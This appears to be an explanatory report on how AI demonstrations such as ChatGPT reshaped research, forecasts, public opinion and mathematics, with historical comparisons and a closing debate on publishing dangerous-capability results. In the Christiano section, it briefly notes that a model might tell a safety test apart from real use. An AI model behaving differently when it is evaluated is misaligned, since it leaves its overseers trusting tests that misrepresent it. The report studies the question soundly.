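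Researchers moved to other work. At the same conference a year later, Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, saw little except work on prompting and evaluating language models. Beltagy helped build open models. Julian Michael moved into AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became more interested in making models work in other cultures. The usual plan in India had been to have a model answer in English and then translate the result, but a maths problem translated into Hindi this way might ask children to divide a key lime pie, which most of them would never have heard of. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, tested the limits of the new models and found that they suddenly became bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits.

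The same interviews make it doubtful that ChatGPT started this change. Michael recalled that many projects were "dropped on the floor" in 2018, when Google released BERT, an earlier language model that broke records on many of the field's standard tests. GPT-3 shocked several other interviewees in 2020. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Potts expected to expose it as a party trick and had to admit to his group that he couldn't.

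So the specialists had over two years' warning, but many carried on as before until ChatGPT came out. Dugan said knowing about GPT-3 was almost like having a secret. ChatGPT ended that by showing the same thing to managers, funders and students at once, which is how common knowledge would work. Nazneen Rajani said that within about two weeks of the launch, her employer, Hugging Face, had fired part of its research team and told the rest to build large models or train them to follow instructions. The company already distributed language models, so it probably learned less about the technology than about what everyone would now want.

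ChatGPT was also better than GPT-3, so publicity can't account for all of the change. The 19 people knew how things had turned out, so they may remember the break as sharper than it was. Publication data do fit their account of a field in upheaval. Movva and colleagues found that half of the first authors on 2023 papers about large language models came from other parts of computer science. But the number of newcomers to language research had been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s.

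The field's norm against studying private models also weakened. In 2020 many researchers frowned on studies of GPT-3 because it was a private product that outsiders had to pay to use and could not inspect. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen gave up on writing a new test for it, calling such work "product testing for free". By the end of 2023 studies of private models were common. McCoy still thinks that researchers should choose systems whose training data they can examine, and that they have become "LLM-ologists" instead of scientists. That norm could return, particularly now that fully open models exist. Researchers seem much less likely to return to writing dissertations on tasks that a free chatbot already does well.

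### How far ChatGPT changed researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which each outcome had a 50 per cent chance in the combined forecasts.

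| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, several competing chatbots and Stable Diffusion all came out in that interval, so respondents who changed their minds could have been reacting to any of these, or to papers that few outsiders read. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a weak form of general AI had already come forward by about a decade in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT launched, after a run of new models from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

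The two surveys also drew on different groups. In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two conferences, and in 2023 it invited researchers who had published in six venues. Only about one in six or seven of those invited replied each time, so a change in who chose to answer could have moved the result.

The answers are also very sensitive to wording. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, yet the 2023 forecasts for these two milestones are 69 years apart, more than five times the shift between the surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, warn that forecasting is difficult even for experts. The surveys are better evidence that researchers as a group came to expect faster progress than of how many years any one event took off their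 estimates.

Researchers have also moved their forecasts later. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for every occupation became 26 years later, and the date for every task hardly changed, even though OpenAI had released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the meantime. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at AI research in 2027, although their median estimates were somewhat later. That November he wrote that progress had been slower than in the scenario, and gave his own estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

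A year later the mood had changed again. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic had said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work. But someone who considers 2027 possible may still give it less than even odds. The researchers in the 2023 survey had already put a 10 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2027. Researchers would have to ask for the same probabilities again to tell how far expectations have moved since then.

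### Public opinion before and after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
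| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Pew carried out the second survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The chatbot was already famous among people who follow technology, but the public was hardly more concerned about AI than a year before. The jump of 14 percentage points came over the next eight months. In that time, GPT-4 came out, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models, and well-known scientists warned that AI might cause human extinction. By July 2023 only 18 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, so many people must have become concerned without trying it. News coverage and the warnings probably mattered more to them than the demonstration, though both would have attracted less attention without it.

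Two years later the concern had barely faded, although Anthony Downs's attention cycle would lead us to expect a faster decline. It had not grown either, even though the models had improved a great deal.

Polls from September 2026 used different questions, so they can't extend the series, but they suggest that worry remained widespread. Hashim and colleagues report that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In another poll, 60 per cent wanted to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead. Yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important. Downs's theory fits this ranking better, since people can worry about a problem for years without putting it near the top of their list.

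### Mathematicians and AI proofs

Before 2026, a mathematician who solved a famous problem usually got the credit and explained the solution to everyone else. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the agents found a singularity, a case in which a smooth flow breaks down.

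AI models had been proving decades-old conjectures all summer, but many mathematicians still found the news sudden, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The angry audience kept interrupting him with questions.

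On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, a famous problem is useful because people who solve it usually find new ideas, which others then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. A company that only wants the answer can announce it hurriedly and move on, without isolating the new ideas or citing the work it relied on. The medallists feared that mathematicians would have many more true statements but less understanding.

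More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but not everyone agreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the medallists were criticising. He argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before and already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, has no obvious conflict of interest, and his objection is harder to answer. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades, and wrote that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford, who admits to fearing for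 his own job, argues against preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working.

Critics and supporters reached one compromise. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with about a million dollars of computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about as many people applied to take part or judge. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the two sides then agreed that teams would look for new proofs of old results instead, and that some would spend two months writing up their work with mentors. Both AI companies dropped out as sponsors along the way. The new format rewards the understanding that the medallists want while still letting students use AI.

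Credit for results has been more contentious. In August, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had ignored recent human work when it announced an earlier result. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Nobody openly rejects the old norm of citing earlier work, so the dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed it.

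There is less agreement on who counts as an author. In May OpenAI published its work on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It listed only "OpenAI" as the author. One of its researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, defended this on the grounds that the whole company had contributed, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also reserves authorship for people. But some mathematicians refused to sign it because they would credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof, according to Silicon Reckoner's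 *Quick clarification on authorship*. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI and lists Claude as an author, Quanta Magazine reported in November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

Mathematicians had started using AI before they agreed on any of this. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined all 152 papers that appeared on a preprint server in two fields between 14 and 18 September. In 53 of them (35 per cent), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. These papers came out within ten days of the announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof, so their authors had probably done most of the work before it. The proof may have changed how mathematicians felt about AI, but it probably didn't lead most of these authors to use it.

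The true share was probably higher, since 85 of the papers had no statement about AI. Only six had a statement that their authors had not used it. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, asked every paper's authors for a statement, and several promised to add one. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship, though that figure may not be comparable with this count, which covered only two fields.

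A norm of disclosure seems to be forming, partly because people are asking for disclosure and publishers can require it. Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require a statement with every new submission by the end of the year. Authors may still fill it in as briefly as some machine learning researchers fill in the NeurIPS checklist.

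## Which demonstrations were followed by a retreat?

Several famous demonstrations led to little new spending, or to spending that largely ended within a decade or so. Machine translation lost most of its American funding about twelve years after the Georgetown-IBM demonstration in New York, and IBM sold the health business it had built on Watson's Jeopardy! victory. The American space budget also didn't stay high for long after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite to which many writers compared AlphaGo.

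### The selection problem

AlphaGo, GPT-2, ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview are famous partly because people think they changed things, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often demonstrations do so. Suppose companies stage 50 demonstrations and 5 have lasting effects. Ten years later, writers remember those 5 and have forgotten most of the others. Anyone who studies only the 5 will conclude that demonstrations nearly always have lasting effects, when only 10 per cent did. They may also credit something the 5 have in common, such as a large audience or a beaten champion, without noticing that many of the other 45 had it too.

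Researchers could avoid this by choosing the demonstrations before looking at their outcomes, for example by taking every AI demonstration that made a particular newspaper's front page. The cases below were not chosen that way, and failures can become famous too, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common retreats are. But they show that a large audience isn't enough to produce an irreversible shift, and comparing them with the successes gives some idea of what else is needed.

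### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how little the translation program could do. It had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules for choosing between two translations or swapping neighbouring words. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal", so the program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". It did not analyse grammar, and none of the sixty or so test sentences was a question or contained a negative. Most were about chemistry, and the rules could have handled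 more sentences of the same pattern. The reporters liked the twenty or so sentences on other subjects best, but the designers had written dictionary entries to fit those.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". Other researchers were dismissive, and the US government gave Georgetown no funding for more than two years. But Soviet engineers had read about the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a similar prototype ready to show. That June, Georgetown received its first grant, apparently because of the Soviet interest. The grant was officially from the National Science Foundation, but the money came from the CIA. After a few months, the Georgetown researchers gave up on the 1954 approach and started again.

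In October 1963 the agencies paying for this research asked for an independent review. The review committee, ALPAC, reported in November 1966 that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee also found that the government had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. At an Air Force office, machine translation with human correction took 109 days, while outside contractors took at least 65.

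Uncorrected machine translations were cheaper to produce, but ALPAC assumed that people needed twice as long to read them. The extra time cost the government money for every reader, so human translation was cheaper overall for any document that more than about 20 people would read.

Dostert had staged the 1954 demonstration to attract funding, but twelve years later it became an argument for cutting funding. ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences beside the output of later systems to show that the early ones were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. But the committee's chairman had a point when he wrote, in a statement printed in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), that experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

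ALPAC estimated that machine translation research had cost $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more likely, because the larger figure includes unrelated research and probably a lot of computer equipment. The chairman wrote a statement because people feared that the report, read alone, would also end support for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. It recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on the field. That is more than machine translation had received per year by either estimate, so the committee wanted to redirect the money rather than save it.

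The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, although Hutchins warns against exaggerating its effect. Harvard's project had already ended in 1964 and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, while a group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975. For years, researchers treated an interest in machine translation as "something to keep quiet about", and as late as 1984 a conference held a panel on whether there could be another ALPAC. The enthusiasm had lasted about ten years and the neglect that followed lasted about twenty, so the disappointment seems to have been harder to reverse. Neither was permanent, since machine translation is now an everyday product, though it works by quite different methods.

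### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and understand speech. Work began in 1982. The ministry had no working machine to show when it announced the plan, so this case is about what expectations can do without a demonstration. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that the announcement set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade.

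In the United States, a group of companies formed a joint research centre in Texas. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, started the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent just over $1 billion on it in ten years. Britain announced the Alvey programme in April 1983, at a planned cost of £350 million over five years (roughly $540 million at the time). The government was to pay about £200 million of this.

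Lord Trefgarne, a minister, told the House of Lords that Britain had to respond to a major Japanese initiative. When a member asked how much Japan was spending, he was sure that it was "fairly substantial" but had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey committee's report, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the Japanese project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, although the Los Angeles Times (1989) had described it as a multibillion-dollar effort. Both governments had therefore responded with programmes larger than Japan's, though theirs also covered more kinds of technology.

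Fear of Japan did not create all of this spending. Trefgarne said that the British government's share would not add to existing budgets. For the American programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) lists Japan as one of four causes. The other three were that computer scientists at DARPA already believed chips, computer design and AI were ready for big advances, that President Reagan was increasing military research, and that two managers at the agency, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, were together unusually good at getting a programme approved. Many members of Congress found the Japanese threat more alarming than the Soviet one, so fear of Japan probably made the money easier to get.

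Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting many of its goals. Its leaders had chosen specialised machines and an unusual style of programming, while the computer industry had gone in another direction. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Tech Monitor reported that the software would be of little use until someone paid to convert it for ordinary computers, and that most of the companies involved had built only one-off prototypes.

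The rival programmes faded too. Funding for Alvey shrank from 1988 and other schemes replaced it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*. DARPA gradually dropped the goal of machine intelligence and turned to fast computers for scientific calculation. When Strategic Computing closed on 30 June 1993, "only the accountants noticed", Roland and Shiman write. The programme's best-known product was a line of computers from Thinking Machines. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90 per cent of them went to federal agencies or military contractors. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

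The Japanese and British programmes ended more or less when their governments had planned from the start, so it would be wrong to call all this a collapse. Japan also gained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers trained in advanced computer science, and began another joint research project with its computer industry. But spending that stops on schedule isn't an irreversible change, and by the mid-1990s none of the three governments was still trying to build the machines that had caused the alarm.

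### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York in May 1997. The match was front-page news around the world, and many people took it as a turning point for machines, as they later did AlphaGo's win in Seoul. But Deep Blue's win set off no comparable wave of national programmes or investment. IBM declined a rematch and retired the computer.

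AlphaGo's methods were easier to use elsewhere than Deep Blue's. Deep Blue relied on special chips that let it examine about 200 million chess positions a second, and on a formula for judging positions that chess experts had helped to write and tune. Neither was much use for anything but chess. IBM did apply its experience of building large parallel computers to Blue Gene, a $100 million supercomputer project announced in 1999, but that was a small effort for a company of its size. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which by 2016 were already recognising speech and sorting photographs in everyday products. Investors impressed by AlphaGo could therefore choose from many more companies using related technology than investors could in 1997.

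Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion might have had more effect at a better time for AI. In the late 1990s investors were excited about the internet, and AI had a poor reputation after the disappointments of the previous decade. Chess players did change how they prepared, but they learned mainly from programs that ran on ordinary personal computers, which were improving regardless of Deep Blue.

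### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many ways and pressed the buzzer if the best score was high enough. IBM then tried to build a business on Watson. In 2014 it announced a $1 billion investment in a new Watson division. It later spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and promised that Watson would help doctors choose cancer treatments.

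Medicine was much harder for Watson than the quiz. A quiz question has one right answer, usually written down somewhere, whereas patients' records are full of gaps and abbreviations, and specialists often disagree about the best treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations that Watson made in tests with invented patients. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell most of its health-data business to a private equity firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

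Watson's victory was genuine, and unlike the Georgetown team, IBM had not known the questions in advance. But IBM wrongly assumed that the ability would carry over to a job that customers would pay for, so its investment lasted only until about the time hospitals found that the ability did not carry over. Watson did influence South Korea's Exobrain project, which made a quiz its target. IBM has also kept the name, and it introduced a set of AI products called watsonx six months after ChatGPT came out.

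### What Sputnik left behind

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had two new agencies and a major education law. The defence secretary set up ARPA, later renamed DARPA, in February 1958, over the objections of the armed forces. Congress created NASA that summer and passed the National Defense Education Act in September, with about $1 billion for student loans, science teaching and foreign languages.

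These institutions lasted, though not always for their original purpose. ARPA soon lost its role coordinating the country's military space projects and had to find another, according to Issues in Science and Technology. It turned to long-term research, and 25 years later it was running Strategic Computing. Congress renamed the student loans Perkins loans in the 1980s and did not let the programme expire until 2017.

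NASA's large share of the federal budget did not last. It peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the agency NASA replaced, then fell to about 1 per cent by 1975 and has been below half a per cent in the 2020s. After inflation, NASA's budget has fallen by only about half since the peak, but its share has fallen further because total government spending has grown. Sputnik did not directly cause the peak. President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and the budget was already shrinking when the astronauts landed in 1969. A project needs less money as it nears its goal, but an agency has staff, suppliers and members of Congress who want it to find another goal.

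Some of the response to Sputnik would have come anyway. The United States had announced its own satellite project in 1955, and members of Congress were already working on federal aid for students. Sputnik gave them a reason to act quickly and made the aid hard to oppose.

Sputnik also changed an international norm. The Eisenhower administration had worried that other countries would object to satellites passing over their territory, as they would to a spy plane. Sputnik flew over dozens of countries, and hardly any government protested. Four days after the launch, a Pentagon official told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour. Governments have accepted such flights ever since, partly because those that could launch satellites wanted to keep flying their own.

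### Fuel cells after the hype

Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied what happened when excitement faded about stationary fuel cells, which produce electricity and heat for buildings from hydrogen or natural gas. Newspaper coverage in German-speaking countries peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* alone ran 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Expectations then dropped sharply as products failed to appear.

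Ruef and Markard expected research and development to suffer, but found that it carried on largely as before. One-off conferences peaked in 2002 and then became less common, while regular conference series, which depend on lasting interest from participants, held up. The European Union increased its support after 2003. Ruef and Markard give two explanations. People now expected fuel cells to take longer, but still believed in the broader story of a cleaner energy system that made them worth developing. Companies and governments had also set up programmes and networks during the excitement, and these then continued independently of it. The findings give some evidence, from after the hype, for Harro van Lente's idea that promises turn into requirements.

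*Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a study of hydrogen technology, found that disappointment did the most harm where people had not turned their high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that some organisations were much more sensitive than others to changes in expectations.

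These results count against the simple view that funding rises and falls with attention. But Ruef and Markard could follow the industry for only a few years after the peak, and continued research isn't the same as success, since a laboratory can hold conferences for a long time without selling anything. Machine translation also had ten years of funding before ALPAC reported, and someone studying it in 1962 might well have concluded that its funding was safe.

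### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists had been editing human embryos in the laboratory since 2015, so few specialists doubted that it could be done. People were shocked that someone had started a pregnancy with edited embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this, and most scientists in the field thought it was much too early to try.

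He Jiankui's announcement led to stricter rules. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited embryo has faced up to seven years in prison. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium, and the World Health Organization set up a committee to advise governments on overseeing the technology. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said that he wanted to edit embryos too, but the Russian health ministry said that doing so would be premature.

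In Cristina Bicchieri's terms, a norm already existed, and He's announcement tested it in public. Scientists could already assume that their colleagues disapproved. After the announcement, they saw one another say so, which strengthened the normative expectation. The Chinese government also added a punishment. If nobody had objected, the same announcement might have ended the norm.

The stricter rules have lasted for several years, but they have not been tested much because hardly anyone was making money from edited embryos. That may be changing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an American start-up, Preventive, had raised $30 million for embryo-editing research. The company said it would not go ahead unless it could show the technique was safe. If it ever does, it will have investors with a reason to want the rules relaxed, which He Jiankui did not have.

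### What separates the lasting shifts from the passing ones

| Case | Knowledge | Institutions | Spending | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | Little; the team soon dropped the method | Few survived | Mostly ended by the late 1960s | Researchers avoided the subject for years |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Trained engineers and free software | Replaced by other programmes | Ended or redirected by 1993 | No clear change |
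| Deep Blue, 1997 | A machine can beat the world chess champion | None of note | Little to begin with | Players train with computers, mostly for other reasons |
| Watson, 2011 | A machine can win a general quiz | IBM sold the health business | Mostly written off | No clear change |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Satellites work | NASA, DARPA and, until 2017, student loans | NASA's share down by about nine-tenths | Governments accept satellites overhead |
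| Fuel cells, 2001 | Research continued | Conference series and public programmes | Public support grew | No clear change |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Edited embryos can become living children | New criminal law in China | Little, until recently | Stronger rule against it |

Private spending seems to last when people can soon use and sell what they saw demonstrated. A good test is whether a stranger could use the system on their own problem, without the developer's help, and get a result worth more than it cost. Anyone could do that with ChatGPT on the day it came out. The Georgetown program could translate almost nothing except the sentences its designers had chosen. Deep Blue could only play chess, and hospitals needed years of IBM's help to find out whether Watson was useful. The test should be applied at the time, because afterwards it is too easy to call whatever failed unusable. IBM's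 managers presumably believed in 2014 that Watson would sell, but they could have seen that no hospital was yet using it without extensive help.

After both Sputnik and He's announcement, a government wrote its response into law within about three years, while the shock was fresh, and the law didn't depend on continued excitement to stay in force. Usefulness doesn't explain why these institutions lasted, since Sputnik wasn't a product people could buy and the law that followed He's announcement exists to stop people from using what he demonstrated. By contrast, the programmes that answered the Fifth Generation had budgets and end dates, so they needed new support every few years and eventually stopped getting it.

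Seven cases chosen with hindsight can't prove this, and fuel cells fit it badly because research on them continued for years without much of a market. Governments funded part of that research because they wanted cleaner energy, and they still wanted it after newspapers lost interest. A demonstration may therefore also have lasting effects if it offers a solution to a problem that outlasts the excitement. ALPAC's strongest argument against machine translation was that the US government had no such problem, because it already had more translators than it needed.

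## Does publishing dangerous capability results speed up AI more than it reduces risk?

Publishing evidence of a specific danger has probably reduced risk more than it has sped up AI, although nobody has measured either effect. The developers most able to exploit such evidence were mostly working on the same abilities already, whereas governments had more to learn from it. The balance is less clear for general measures of how fast AI is improving, because investors have cited them as a reason to spend more.

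### The argument for keeping quiet

The case against publishing is that showing something is possible attracts money and effort, so AI advances faster and there is less time to make it safe. Nobody can take the result back if publishing it turns out to have been a mistake.

The argument is more worrying because dangerous abilities are often valuable too. Criminals and security companies can both use a model that finds flaws in software. Evidence that AI can do AI research would alarm regulators and excite investors for the same reason.

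It is less clear how much time would be lost. A result changes a developer's plans only if the developer doubted that the goal was within reach, so publishing does little to speed up a company already spending all it can. Ben Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought similar work at other large developers forward by six months, and many of them still had doubts when it came out in 2020. Even if the result is permanent, the loss of time may not be, since faster progress now could mean slower progress later. The argument also leaves out any good that publishing does.

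### Harmful detail and harmful attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms, three of which matter here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A skilled developer can work out the details, and may be more likely to try after a demonstration that it can be done.
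- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary saves a lot of time by learning which ones worry the experts.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it dealt with the data hazard by withholding the details of unpatched flaws. But it could not withhold the idea that a language model can find serious flaws in every major operating system, because that was what it was announcing. Investors and rival developers don't need a working exploit to conclude that this kind of AI is worth building, so a report can speed up AI development even after its developer removes every technical detail.

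Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. He also described how a country with a large military lead can harm itself by extending that lead. If it can't keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, inventing new generations faster gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. He suggested that such a country might want to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. By that reasoning, a leading AI company speeds up its rivals when it builds a more capable model, and what it chooses to publish only partly determines by how much.

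Bostrom catalogued ways information can do harm. He did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

### Christiano's reply

In 2023, Paul Christiano made the fullest case for publishing such results. He ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. The team soon became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano had encouraged its work from the start, so he was partly defending his own project. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that so many considerations favoured publishing.

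Christiano began with what goes wrong when people underestimate AI. A developer that underrates its model will not spend enough on protecting it from theft, because the harm from a leak depends on what the model can do. Even a cautious developer might rely on a safety test without realising that the model can distinguish the test from real use. Reckless policies are also easier to defend while the facts are unclear. He expected that, without a dramatic accident, information about capabilities would be one of the main things to prompt governments to act.

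He expected it to have less effect on investment. Many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could and were running short of chips and trained researchers, so each additional enthusiast would make less difference. Policy responses seemed to depend more on consensus and clarity. Published results would also mostly inform outsiders, since people who worked with language models every day already had a good sense of what the models could do.

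Christiano doubted that evaluators would reveal many ideas that others wouldn't soon discover themselves. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that they could get it to reason in steps before answering. AI progress depends on hardware, talent, funding, customers and good research ideas, and he thought people who worried about acceleration tended to greatly overestimate how much each new influence contributes.

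He also rejected the idea that silence is the safe default. He thought that wrongly keeping the public uninformed could be as catastrophic as speeding up AI, so the decision should rest on the best available estimates of harms and benefits.

He estimated, in what he called a "wild guess", that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He also thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and better understanding lowers it by a fifth, to 8 per cent. By his ratio, acceleration would then add back 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. He would have to be wrong by a factor of at least five for publishing to do more harm than good. That margin would be comfortable if he had measured the ratio, but he had no data from which to calculate it.

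### A day now for half a day later

Christiano argued, in part, that early investment uses up gains that would otherwise come later. If AI companies buy all the available chips this year, they can train bigger models next year, but they can't expand the same way again until manufacturers make more chips. He applied this argument especially to agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out a task in many steps. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and much less on agents. He feared that this would leave many easy improvements to be made all at once later, when the underlying models were more dangerous.

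He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day now, about half a day would come back later, as progress slowed for lack of easy improvements. He also guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much as a present one. By then, researchers would be able to study dangerous behavior in more capable systems, and governments would be taking the subject more seriously. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day in present days, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

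v × r − 1.

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, this is zero, so the acceleration does no net harm. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8. The table also shows results for two other values of v.

| Days returned (r) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

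If later days are worth no more than present ones, every value in his range is a loss. The extra value of later days also depends on people using them well. A government that ignores the problem until the end gains nothing from having its extra day at a more important moment.

Christiano added a qualification in a footnote. If everything that goes into AI arrives a day early, AI arrives a day early too, so days can't come back for every kind of progress, and r must average zero. He expected r to be positive for software and for investment specific to machine learning, but well below zero for more and better computing hardware. At r = −0.5 and v = 2, the net effect of one day's acceleration is −2. A published result may therefore be harmless if it mainly leads people to write better software for agents, but quite harmful if it leads them to finance chip factories.

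Christiano was relaxed about agents partly because he thought that an agent that works through steps a person can read is safer than a single larger model that does the same job internally. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed this because he expected developers to train agents by trial and error on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make the agents much harder to audit. But he still agreed with Christiano that sharing information about what language models could do was good on balance.

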